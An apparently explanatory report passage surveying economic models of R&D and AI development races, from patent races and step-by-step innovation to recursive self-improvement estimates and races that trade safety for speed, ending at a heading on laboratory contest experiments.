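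The change in spending when one firm first takes the lead is harder to predict. Being closer to the prize encourages the leader to work faster, but its rival may slow down, which lets the leader relax. In most of the simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The follower never sped up, although Grossman and Shapiro gave an example in which it would. A follower is most likely to quit when the prize is small or the fixed cost of running a research programme is high. Catching up would only bring it into an expensive contest on equal terms, which may not be worth the cost of catching up.

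In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found a similar pattern in a race where only the gap between the firms matters. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. The leader therefore tends to pull further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance. This would make a capability lead last longer than it would by luck alone.

Followers sometimes try harder than leaders. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog and, by his account, beat the Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. He argued that existing models couldn't explain this. In his own model, firms accumulate knowledge that keeps helping them even when they spend less. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can therefore ease off, and the follower eventually works harder. The leader's advantage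 then tends to shrink, so whether its dominance increases depends partly on how much past research helps without further spending.

### A race with no finish line

All of these races end when someone wins the patent. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms that go on innovating indefinitely. The state of the race is how many more innovations one firm has made than the other. The leader can't win outright, but it can get far enough ahead to be secure for a long time.

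Hörner found that competition isn't generally fiercest when the firms are closest. The leader invests when it is far enough ahead that more success could put it out of its rival's reach. The firm behind invests to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach.

The next innovation can matter more when the gap is larger. Suppose a firm earns the same in every month it leads, however far ahead it is, and a follower gives up once it is four innovations behind. At a gap of three, one more success would make the leader's position safe, so the leader has a strong reason to invest and the follower has a strong reason to prevent that success. At a gap of one, the follower would still have time to recover if the leader succeeded again, so less may depend on the next innovation. In Hörner's model, the gap at which a follower gives up depends on the cost of effort and what it achieves.

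Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) point out in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* that small changes in a model's assumptions determine whether it predicts that two firms will keep competing or that one will settle into a lasting lead while total research spending falls. Someone with only a rough idea of the costs and rewards of AI development could therefore use the theory to defend either forecast.

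### How closely AI development fits

AI development differs most from a patent race in that the first developer to reach a capability gains no exclusive right to it. The second can sell a model that does the same thing, so a follower has less reason to quit. In the example with steps, a follower with three steps left gave up when the leader had one left. If finishing second earned $30 million, the follower could take three single steps for $15 million and make a $15 million profit. It would have little reason to hurry, but it would keep going and eventually reach the same capability as the leader.

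The lack of exclusive rights also limits what an AI leader can achieve by investing to keep others out. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent could protect its whole market by winning one patent, whereas an AI developer would have to close off every route to a comparable model, including routes nobody has discovered yet. Reinganum's argument for holding back is weaker in AI, at least while rivals are close behind. A new model takes sales from the developer's previous one, but if a competitor is about to release something better, the developer would soon lose those sales anyway.

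A developer that reaches one level of capability immediately starts competing for the next, so Hörner's model is a better guide to AI development than a model of a race for a single patent. If a very large lead would be hard to reverse, perhaps because the best model speeds up its owner's research, both the leader and its nearest rivals have reason to spend heavily well before anyone is that far ahead. The leader has less to gain by extending its lead if no lead is ever safe.

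Rivals also can't see everything a developer is doing before it releases a model. Real patent races have the same problem. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, estimate that 10–11% of patents involve a race. They note that the American patent office generally keeps an application secret for at least 18 months, so a firm may keep racing after it has lost. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model firms that improve their inventions without knowing how far their rivals have got.

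Secrecy in AI is only partial, because large purchases of compute attract attention and researchers change jobs. It can still last for much of a lead, if PitchBook's half-life of six to twelve months is about right. If a developer can train and test a model for four months before its rivals learn how good it is, a follower has time to catch up before the leader can respond. The leader therefore can't safely slow down just because its released model is still the best.

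## Repeated innovation and market share

A developer that releases a series of models earns money from each according to how many customers choose it. How much it gains from improving a model therefore depends on how readily customers switch.

### From quality to market share

Economists often describe such choices with the logit formula. Each buyer compares two products on quality, which here means what the product is worth to a typical buyer minus its price. The buyer then adds a personal preference, which differs from one buyer to the next. If firm A's quality exceeds firm B's by d, A's share of sales is

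share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

The number e is about 2.718, and the scale, s, measures how widely tastes vary. If A leads by 0.5, it makes 62% of sales when tastes vary widely (s = 1) and 88% when they vary little (s = 0.25). The scale is probably low for work that buyers can check, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't, and higher where buyers care about a model's tone or already have an account with a particular cloud company.

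Only the difference in quality affects the shares. If both firms improve by the same amount, neither gains a customer, although both paid for the improvement. Suppose s is 1, A leads by 0.5, and the firms divide $1 billion of yearly profit in proportion to their sales. Either firm can spend $100 million to raise its quality by 0.5.

| | A's share | A's profit after research | B's profit after research |
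|---|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | 62% | $622 million | $378 million |
| Only A invests | 73% | $631 million | $269 million |
| Only B invests | 50% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Both invest | 62% | $522 million | $278 million |

Each firm earns more by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest. Each ends up $100 million poorer than if neither had. Customers get better products, but the firms' market shares stay the same.

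In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) reach the same result in a model where firms compete by lowering their costs and consumers spend a fixed amount on each industry's products. If both firms cut their costs by the same proportion, they cut their prices by that proportion too, and their revenues and profits don't change.

A leader can also use its advantage to charge a higher price. If A charged 0.5 more, typical buyers would find the two products equally attractive and A's share would fall to 50%, but it would earn more on each sale. Two companies can therefore split the market evenly even when one has a more capable product.

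### Why level firms invest most

An improvement wins the most customers when the firms are level. With s at 0.25, a firm that improves by 0.1 gains 10 percentage points of the market if it was level with its rival, and less than 4 if it was already 0.5 ahead. Aghion, Harris and their co-authors built this idea into a model of step-by-step innovation. Two firms compete in each industry, and every innovation lowers a firm's costs by a fixed percentage. A follower must draw level with the leader before it can pass, but a single success brings it level however far behind it was.

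When two firms are level in technology, they undercut each other and lose much of their profit, so the industry earns less than when one firm is ahead. Getting ahead adds more to a firm's profit than catching up does, because a firm that gets ahead leaves this price war and a firm that catches up enters it. In a version of the model where innovations are very large, Aghion, Harris and colleagues proved that firms do the most research when they are level.

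*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) simplifies the model so that the leader is never more than one step ahead. If the leader innovated again, the follower would automatically learn its previous technology, so the leader does no research. Competition in this version is the degree to which two firms with equal technology fail to collude on high prices. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year and a follower earns nothing. Research that produces n expected innovations a year costs $50n² million a year, and a follower also copies the leader for free at an expected rate of 0.4 times a year. Ignoring discounting, the model gives these results.

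| Yearly profit of each level firm | Level firm's research speed | Follower's research speed | Share of time the firms are level | Average length of a lead | Innovations a year, including catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (no price competition) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 41% | 13 months | 1.11 |
| $30 million | 0.85 | 0.45 | 33% | 14 months | 1.13 |
| $0 (full price competition) | 1.07 | 0.35 | 26% | 16 months | 1.11 |

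Fiercer competition makes level firms do more research, because they earn less while they are level. It makes followers do less, because when level firms earn nothing, catching up brings no immediate profit, only a chance to get ahead later. In the longer version of the model, followers do almost no research if the two products are identical and innovations are small. Leads therefore last longer in the more competitive market.

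The last column rises and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U. When competition is weak, firms are level more of the time, so more competition mostly speeds firms up. When it is strong, one firm is usually behind, so more competition mostly discourages followers. The effect is small in this example, though, with only 2% more innovations in the middle row than in the other two.

### The British evidence

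Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found a much steeper curve in British data. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by firms' profit margins after capital costs, treating lower margins as a sign of more competition. Patenting peaked in industries where that margin was about 5%. The fitted curve implies roughly 36% fewer patents at a margin of 10%.

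Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the creation of the European single market, and their estimate of the curve barely changed. Two further predictions held. The productivity gap between the best firm and the rest was wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was higher and steeper where firms were closer in productivity.

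The evidence that innovation falls at high levels of competition is weaker than the evidence that it rises at low levels. A straight line through the same data would slope upwards. When the researchers measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they again found an inverted U, but it was not statistically significant, partly because British firms did not have to report that spending before 1990. The theory also does not always predict a fall. In the longer model, where a leader can get many steps ahead, growth usually keeps rising up to perfect competition, and the inverted U appears only in some cases.

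AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) applies the inverted U to the United States and China, arguing that innovation would fall if one pulled clearly ahead. This confuses how close rivals are with how hard they compete. The curve relates innovation to how hard firms compete for sales, which partly determines how close they are. In the model, fiercer competition leaves firms level less often. The step-by-step argument does support the narrower claim that a given pair of rivals will do more research when they are level.

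### Which way the gap tends to move

In Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, the gap between two firms tends to move in the direction that raises their joint payoff, which is their combined profits minus what they spend on effort.

Suppose that an innovation by the leader would add $6 million to its yearly profit and take $3 million from the follower's, while an innovation by the follower would add $3 million to its own profit and take $6 million from the leader's. The leader has more to gain from innovating, so it works harder and the gap tends to widen. Each step in the leader's favour raises combined profits by $3 million, though neither firm is trying to raise them. If a step were instead worth $3 million to the leader and $6 million to the follower, the follower would work harder and the gap would tend to close.

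Savings on effort can reinforce the effect of profits or oppose it. Both firms save money, for example, when a distant follower gives up. Budd and colleagues also found in simulations that effort and the gap between the firms can reinforce each other unexpectedly. In some equilibria, the follower works harder even though every other influence favours the leader.

When firms divide a fixed amount of profit, as in the logit example, one firm's gain is the other's loss, so joint profits neither widen nor narrow the gap. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, showed that the leader can still pull away, because the follower has a reason to choose worse research. In his model, each firm has a fixed budget and must pick one of two research paths. If both pick the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same.

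Suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. If the leader takes the better path, a follower that does the same will never catch up. A follower that takes the other path has a 20% chance of succeeding while the leader fails, and a 30% chance of failing while the leader succeeds. The follower may accept those odds because it has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind, but on average the gap grows. Cabral compares the leader to a yacht that copies every turn of the boat behind it. His result requires the two paths to be almost equally promising and, in its main form, the leader to be well ahead. The AI race has more than two firms, and he expected such races to be considerably more complicated.

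### Copying and weak protection

Free copying shortens a lead and also changes how much research both firms do. The table below uses the earlier example with full price competition and varies only how quickly a follower can copy.

| Average time to copy without research | Each level firm's yearly research spending | Average length of a lead | Advances in the best technology a year |
|---|---|---|---|
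| Never | $100 million | 20 months | 0.49 |
| 1 year | $27 million | 10 months | 0.64 |
| 5 weeks | $0.5 million | 5 weeks | 0.20 |

Moderate copying cuts research spending by almost three quarters, yet the best technology advances faster because followers catch up more often, and when firms are level, both try to push the technology forward. If copying is very fast, firms have little reason to innovate. Aghion, Harris and colleagues also found, more generally, that a little imitation nearly always raises growth, but that growth falls towards zero as imitation becomes easy.

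They also conjectured that patent law should give the least protection to firms with the largest leads, which face the least competition and do little research. Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, agreed that such firms do less research. In their main example, each step makes a firm 5% more productive. A leader one step ahead keeps 4.8% of its sales as profit, but the eleventh step adds only 2.9 percentage points. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate at a rate of 0.35 a year, leaders one step ahead at 0.29, and followers at 0.22.

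But Acemoglu and Akcigit reached the opposite conclusion about protection. In their simulations, the best policy let a one-step leader's patent expire after about 17 months on average and a two-step leader's after about 12 years, while patents on larger leads never expired. This policy raised growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year. Firms with small leads worked harder because another success would bring both a higher profit and a safer position, which Acemoglu and Akcigit call the trickle-down effect. Weakening protection equally for all leaders discouraged research at every stage.

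These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, and nobody sets a schedule of protection for AI developers, but the reasoning applies to any lead that rivals can copy. Distillation may produce the wrong schedule by protecting large leads the least, since a developer far behind has more to learn from the leader's outputs than one that is nearly level. Developers would then have less reason to build large leads.

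How followers catch up also has a large effect on how often firms are level. In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, firms were level in 24% of industries when one success closed the whole gap. The figure was 2% when each success closed only one step, even though patents now expired after 50 years on average. An AI follower that can jump straight to the leader's current methods will therefore be level far more often than one that has to repeat each stage of the leader's work.

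### Advantages that grow with use

Increasing dominance can also arise because serving more customers improves a firm's product or lowers its costs. Learning by doing is the oldest example. Suppose every doubling of a firm's total output to date cuts its unit cost by 20%. A leader that has made two million units might have a unit cost of $80, against $100 for a rival that has made one million. The leader can charge less, sell more and so learn faster. Cabral says his 1994 paper with Michael Riordan found conditions under which learning by doing makes a leader pull further ahead.

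The leader's advantage stops growing when there is little left to learn. If both firms quadruple their past output, the leader's unit cost falls to $51.20 and the follower's to $64, so the leader's advantage shrinks from $20 a unit to $12.80. If costs can't fall below some minimum, the leader reaches it first and the follower eventually reaches it too. The advantage also shrinks if rivals can learn from the leader's experience as well as their own.

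A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. The logit formula shows how strong the effect must be for one firm to take over. Suppose two products are equally good apart from their networks, s is 1, and each product's quality includes b times its market share in the previous period. One firm starts with 60% of the market. If b is 1, its share falls to 55% and then 52%, and the firms end up level. If b is 3, its share rises to 65% and then 71%, and settles at 93%. The firms end up level unless b is greater than 2s, so the more widely tastes vary, the stronger the network effect must be to keep one firm ahead.

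Network effects stop growing once extra users add nothing that a buyer cares about. They also weaken if customers use several competing suppliers at once (multihoming), because joining one network no longer means leaving another. Chatbots seem to have only a weak direct network effect, since a person's answers don't improve just because other people use the same service. An indirect effect is more plausible, because programmers may write more tools for the most popular model, which then attracts more customers.

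Customer data can produce a similar loop if it reveals mistakes and fixing them attracts more users. But the value of data usually grows much more slowly than the amount. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often users prefer one style of answer to another. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point, and a leader with four times as many has a margin of about half a point. With a million comparisons, the margin is about 0.1 points, and four times as many reduce it only to 0.05, so the leader's extra data hardly matters any more.

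This advantage shrinks when the task stays the same and both firms have enough examples of it. It lasts longer if the most valuable examples are rare, or if customers' needs change so quickly that old data becomes useless and only a firm with many current users can keep up. If a customer's data improves the service only for that customer, it makes switching harder for them but doesn't help the firm win new customers.

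### A law of motion for the gap

A simple equation brings these opposing forces together:

next month's gap = (1 + f − c) × this month's gap

The feedback rate, f, is the fraction by which the gap would grow in a month because being ahead brings the leader benefits such as more revenue, more data or better research tools. The catch-up rate, c, is the fraction of the gap that followers close in a month through copying, published research, hired staff or their own spending. Suppose the gap starts at 10 points on a benchmark.

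| | Converging: f = 0.05, c = 0.15 | Diverging: f = 0.15, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 points | 10 points |
| After 6 months | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| After 12 months | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| After 24 months | 0.8 | 32.3 |

In the converging case, the gap shrinks by 10% a month and halves in about six and a half months. In the diverging case, it grows by 5% a month and doubles in just over fourteen months. The outcome depends on whether the feedback rate or the copying rate is larger.

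Feedback can be valuable even when followers eventually catch up. If the leader's extra profit is proportional to the gap, c − f replaces h, the monthly rate of loss, in the formula for the value of a lead. With negligible discounting, a lead that starts by earning $100 million a month is worth $1 billion in the converging case. If f were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the lead would still disappear eventually but would be worth $2 billion.

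The two rates are unlikely to stay constant. Suppose that c is 0.10 and that feedback saturates, so that f is 0.20 when the gap is tiny and falls by 0.005 for every point of the gap. A gap below 20 points then grows and one above 20 shrinks, so the lead settles at 20 points. The reverse can happen if some rivals stop investing once they are far behind. Suppose that f is 0.10 and that c is 0.15 while the gap is under 20 points but only 0.05 once it is larger. A lead of 15 points then shrinks and a lead of 25 keeps growing, and one unusually successful model could move a developer from a shrinking lead to a growing one.

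Luck also affects the gap from month to month, so Acemoglu and Akcigit give each possible change a probability. At the rates in their main example, a one-step lead has about a 2.4% chance of growing by a step in any month and a 1.8% chance of vanishing, so it grows slightly on average. A lead of two or more steps shrinks on average, because a success by the leader adds only one step, while a success by the follower closes the whole gap.

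## Economic models of AI development races

The feedback and catch-up rates were inputs to the equation for the gap. Economic models written for AI are meant to explain those rates, mostly in terms of how much a better AI system helps its owner build the next one and how much rivals can learn from it.

### When a lead feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs of countries that compete after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. Three feedbacks help the leading bloc. Better AI may speed up further AI development. Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve it. Income from using AI pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still wider use.

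Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both as percentages. Sytsma's simplest case has plenty of chips and investment that responds at once. Leaving out the constants that represent the initial head start, the gaps then follow

yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z

λ₁ is positive if better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying helps the follower, and negative if copying is stronger. λ₂ does the same for the use of AI. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. If λ₁ is positive, the lead grows whatever the other numbers are. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the lead closes when λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than β × ρ and grows without limit when it is smaller.

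Suppose each gap would shrink by 10% a year on its own, and the leader starts 20% ahead in both. If β and ρ are 0.08, the product of the λs is 0.01 and the product of the feedbacks is 0.0064, so the lead falls to 16% after ten years. If β and ρ are 0.12, their product is 0.0144, which is greater than 0.01, so the lead grows to 24% over the same period. In this second case, the two feedbacks together add to the lead faster than copying reduces it, though neither could sustain it alone.

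Reinvested income matters most when chips are scarce. The shortage keeps the leader's advantage in use from growing much beyond its advantage in chips. But the leader also earns more, and if it spends enough of that income on chips, the shortage mainly limits the follower. This can happen even if the technology itself spreads freely.

Sytsma describes 4,000 simulations with widely varying parameters in a shorter account of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40% to 60% of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how fast investment adjusted. AI improving AI contributed to 96% of these cases. Only 82 simulations reached this outcome without it, nearly all through reinvestment in chips. Learning from use was almost never enough by itself. The median time to a hundredfold gap was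 about 10 years when AI improved AI and 14.5 years when it didn't.

Sytsma also tested what happened when the follower slowed the leader's research and limited its access to chips. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. When the follower acted only after the leader's income had reached five times its own, the measures still prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90% of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12% of those driven by AI improving AI.

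Early action works better because the feedback widens the gap in proportion to its current size. In the model, the income gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes, which is 0.69 when the leader earns twice as much as the follower and 1.61 when it earns five times as much. Suppose the feedback adds 20% to the gap each year and the follower can reduce it by 0.2 a year. When the leader earns twice as much, the feedback adds only 0.14, so the gap shrinks. When it earns five times as much, the feedback adds 0.32, so the gap keeps growing, though more slowly than it would without the follower's effort.

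The 40% to 60% is a share of the parameter combinations that Sytsma tried, not an estimate of how likely such dominance is. The weakest assumption is that the feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. If they weaken as it grows, the lead may level off far below a hundredfold. The reinvestment loop is also weaker for AI developers than for countries, because investors fund most of developers' spending. A developer that has fallen behind can raise money against future profits, while a poor country has to save.

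### Competing for first place on a leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, start from how people compare large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. On LM Arena, a public website, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings for each model, both overall and in categories such as coding and creative writing. In the model, each developer divides its investment among these categories, and its payoff is

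payoff = Σ wₖ × (average win rate in category k) − cost of investment

The weight wₖ is how much category k counts. The win rate depends on the difference between the developer's capability and each rival's, much as market share did in the logit formula.

Raman and colleagues then ask when a developer that trails in a category will catch up. They prove that under certain conditions it improves in each period by at least β times its gap to the best rival, where

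β = pμ / (M + pμ)

Here p is the least that one more point of capability can add to the payoff, and M is the fastest that the cost of an extra dollar's worth of research can rise as a developer invests more. The most important number is μ. For a trailing developer, the square of the improvement from a little more investment must be at least μ times its gap, so a developer that is far behind must still have a lot of easy progress left. If p is 0.1, μ is 2 and M is 0.6, then β is 0.25, and the developer makes up a quarter of the distance to where the leader was.

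That closes the gap only if the leader advances by less. The proof that gaps disappear also assumes that returns to investment eventually fall towards zero for everyone, so the leader stops advancing and the others catch up. The opposite happens in Sytsma's simulations when AI improves AI. The developers in the model also look only one period ahead, so none invests to discourage a rival later.

The data fit the catch-up story better than the runaway one. Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. When a developer was 10 points further behind than usual in a category, its next model gained 4.8 points more there. Some of this could be chance, since a developer whose model happens to score badly will usually do better with the next one, but Raman and colleagues found that noise in the ratings couldn't explain all of it. From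 July 2024, the leader's advantage also shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

A 100-point advantage means that users prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. The ratings are therefore a good measure of what ordinary users notice, but a poorer measure of how well models do difficult work. If two models both answer an easy question well, voters can't tell them apart, even if only one could do a week's programming. Some of the crowding in the ratings may therefore reflect differences that voters can't see.

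Developers kept some of their relative strengths and weaknesses. After allowing for how good each developer was overall and how hard each category was, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. For example, Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. The theory explains this by comparative advantage. If each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as the other would, each may invest only in its own. But the differences between developers first grew and then shrank over the period, so specialisation may not protect a developer for long.

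Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure counts four developers with equal shares of the tokens as four, and as fewer if one dominates. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens, so customers didn't insist on the best model but mostly used models close to it. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so they are a poor guide to the whole market.

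Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, carry the idea that only relative capability counts to the case of a leader that stops investing. Its model works as well as before, but rivals improve and its value falls. Leaving out ordinary wear, they calculate the rate of decline as

[1 + θ(1 − 1/N)] × g

where N is the number of firms, g is the rate at which the best technology improves and θ is how strongly customers respond to capability. With four firms and technology that improves by 3% a month, the value falls by 7.5% a month if θ is 2 and by about 5% if θ is 1. Its half-life is nine months in one case and thirteen in the other. Zhang and Zhang also simulate the market, but their results follow from parameters they chose, so they illustrate the mechanism without measuring it. The formula is also an approximation around a market in which all the firms are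 equal, which makes it least reliable for a firm with a large lead.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Catch-up wins on a leaderboard because research gets harder for the leader. If AI does more and more of the research, a better model could make it easier instead. Let A be the efficiency of a developer's algorithms, meaning how little compute it needs to reach a given level of capability, and let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's. If both developers have the same compute and staff, their growth rates could be

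leader's growth = k × (leader's A)^q

follower's growth = k × (follower's A)^q + cG

The exponent q is positive if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. The last term represents spillovers, with c the catch-up rate as before. While the gap is small, it changes at the rate

q × (leader's growth) − c

The first part is also the rate at which the leader's growth speeds up, so a lead compounds only if progress accelerates faster than followers catch up.

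Suppose the best models gain 20 points a year on some index, and the leader is 10 points, or six months, ahead. Spillovers alone would halve the gap in a year. If the pace of progress doubles over that year, the gap stays at 10 points. If it quadruples, the gap grows to 20 points. In both cases the follower ends the year only three months behind, because it now covers the distance faster. Without spillovers, it would still reach each level six months after the leader. Faster research can thus widen a lead in capability without lengthening it in months. To lengthen it in months, the leader needs something its rivals lack, such as more compute.

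The same arithmetic underlies the idea that one actor could become dominant just by growing faster than the others, an argument Sytsma cites from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. An economy that is always a year behind another is 9% smaller when both grow by 10% a year, but half the size when both double every year. The argument is strongest if growth keeps accelerating and the leader can keep its methods to itself. Spillovers shorten the delay and so reduce the difference in size.

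*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether q is positive. It calls progress self-sustaining if AI alone can make it accelerate, with no growth in staff or compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, roughly tripling each year. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double effective research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

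To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

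If this is right, a lead in capability currently tends to shrink even before rivals copy anything, as long as their resources are similar to the leader's. AI's help slows the shrinking but does not reverse it.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure comes from employees' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. One sign of such an increase is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. More recent models may therefore be closer to the threshold.

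In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His prediction is compatible with the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, because full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Automated researchers would still need compute for experiments, and each improvement could still be harder to find than the last. Any acceleration might also be brief. For instance, if software already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed, and further progress then depends on the parts AI can't improve.

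*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. Measured progress doesn't show whether the industry's number is above 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because developers keep buying more compute.

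Even a large gain in research ability might earn a developer little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms faster, from broad ones that customers will pay for. AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks, where a computer can check the answer, while its usefulness in messier work grows slowly. A developer's internal lead would then grow faster than its revenue. The calculation also treats all of AI as one system with no rivals. If a leader has competitors that learn from it, a gain above 15% is not enough by itself to make its lead compound, because the acceleration must also outpace the spillovers to those competitors.

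### Races with a shared danger

A developer can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions range from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which rules it out, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each developer's speed is its skill minus its precautions, and the fastest developer wins.

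Suppose there are two developers, both know that one is 0.2 ahead in skill, and second place is worth nothing. The leader can take precautions of only 0.2 out of a possible 1, because if it took more, the follower could win by taking sufficiently fewer. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%. If second place were worth half as much as first, the follower would have less to gain by winning, so the leader could take precautions of 0.4 and the chance would fall to 60%. If second place were worth at least 80% as much, the leader could take every precaution. Multiplying both prizes by ten would change nothing, because the risk depends on the share of the first prize that a developer loses by coming second.

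Knowing more about rivals makes this race more dangerous, because developers who discover that they are nearly level give up almost all their precautions. Suppose that second place is again worth nothing and that each developer's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If neither developer knows its own skill or its rival's, each takes precautions of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both skills are known, the leader's precautions equal its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

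That result depends on each developer making a single decision that it can't revise. When developers can respond to each other, knowledge can make them safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop AI at full speed until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and further progress by whichever is ahead risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise a firm's profit by 3% with its rival standing still, and carries a 2% risk of disaster, both firms continue. Once the risk matches the gain, both stop, because each knows that the other will see it stop and do the same. By then, they have gone at least as far as a monopolist would.

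If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Distrust has a similar effect, because a firm gains little by stopping if its rival might never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found an exception when trust is moderate. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, which can break an agreement that would otherwise have held. Stopping becomes safe again only if firms learn sooner still.

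*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart development, as real developers can. It also assumes that safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Disaster can strike only while the most capable AI model is above that level. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay within it, an approach Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026.

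Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%, that safety research can keep up with development at half speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant at any higher speed. Both firms' profits then rise by 10% a year if both race at full speed, and by 5% if both keep to half speed. If the risk is below 5% a year, racing is more profitable even when both firms do it, so neither will keep to half speed. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20% a year, so if the risk is above 20%, it would slow down even against a rival that kept racing. Between 5% and 20%, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

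The more profit depends on rank, the less firms gain when both race. If a rival's progress cost a firm 39% instead of 30%, both firms would be better off pacing at any risk above 0.5% a year. But they could still keep racing at risks up to 20% a year, because each would gain as much as before by getting ahead alone.

Pacing also ends leads. A firm that is ahead and close to the safe level holds back while its rival catches up at full speed, and the two then advance together. The leader allows this because keeping its lead would mean a race, which it expects to be worse. If safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

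The model's least realistic assumption may be that safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, since AI developers carry out much of it themselves. The model also includes only two firms, and a third that ignored the danger could undo an agreement between them.

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, which gives a firm time to break an agreement undetected. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the middle range of risk, pacing can last only if the delay before release is short enough. With profits discounted at 30% a year and a 10% yearly risk of disaster, as above, the firms can keep to the slower pace as long as each sees the other's models within 18 months. At a 6% risk, a delay of just over three months is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

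## Laboratory experiments on contests and races

The models described so far assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. Economists test this assumption by paying people to compete in a laboratory. In a typical experiment, each player receives a budget, learns what the prize is worth and decides how much to spend on winning it. The players repeat the contest many times, often against someone new each time so that they can't learn to cooperate. Because the experimenter sets the prize and the rules, economists can calculate exactly what each player should spend in equilibrium, which they can't do for a real company.

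### How much people overspend

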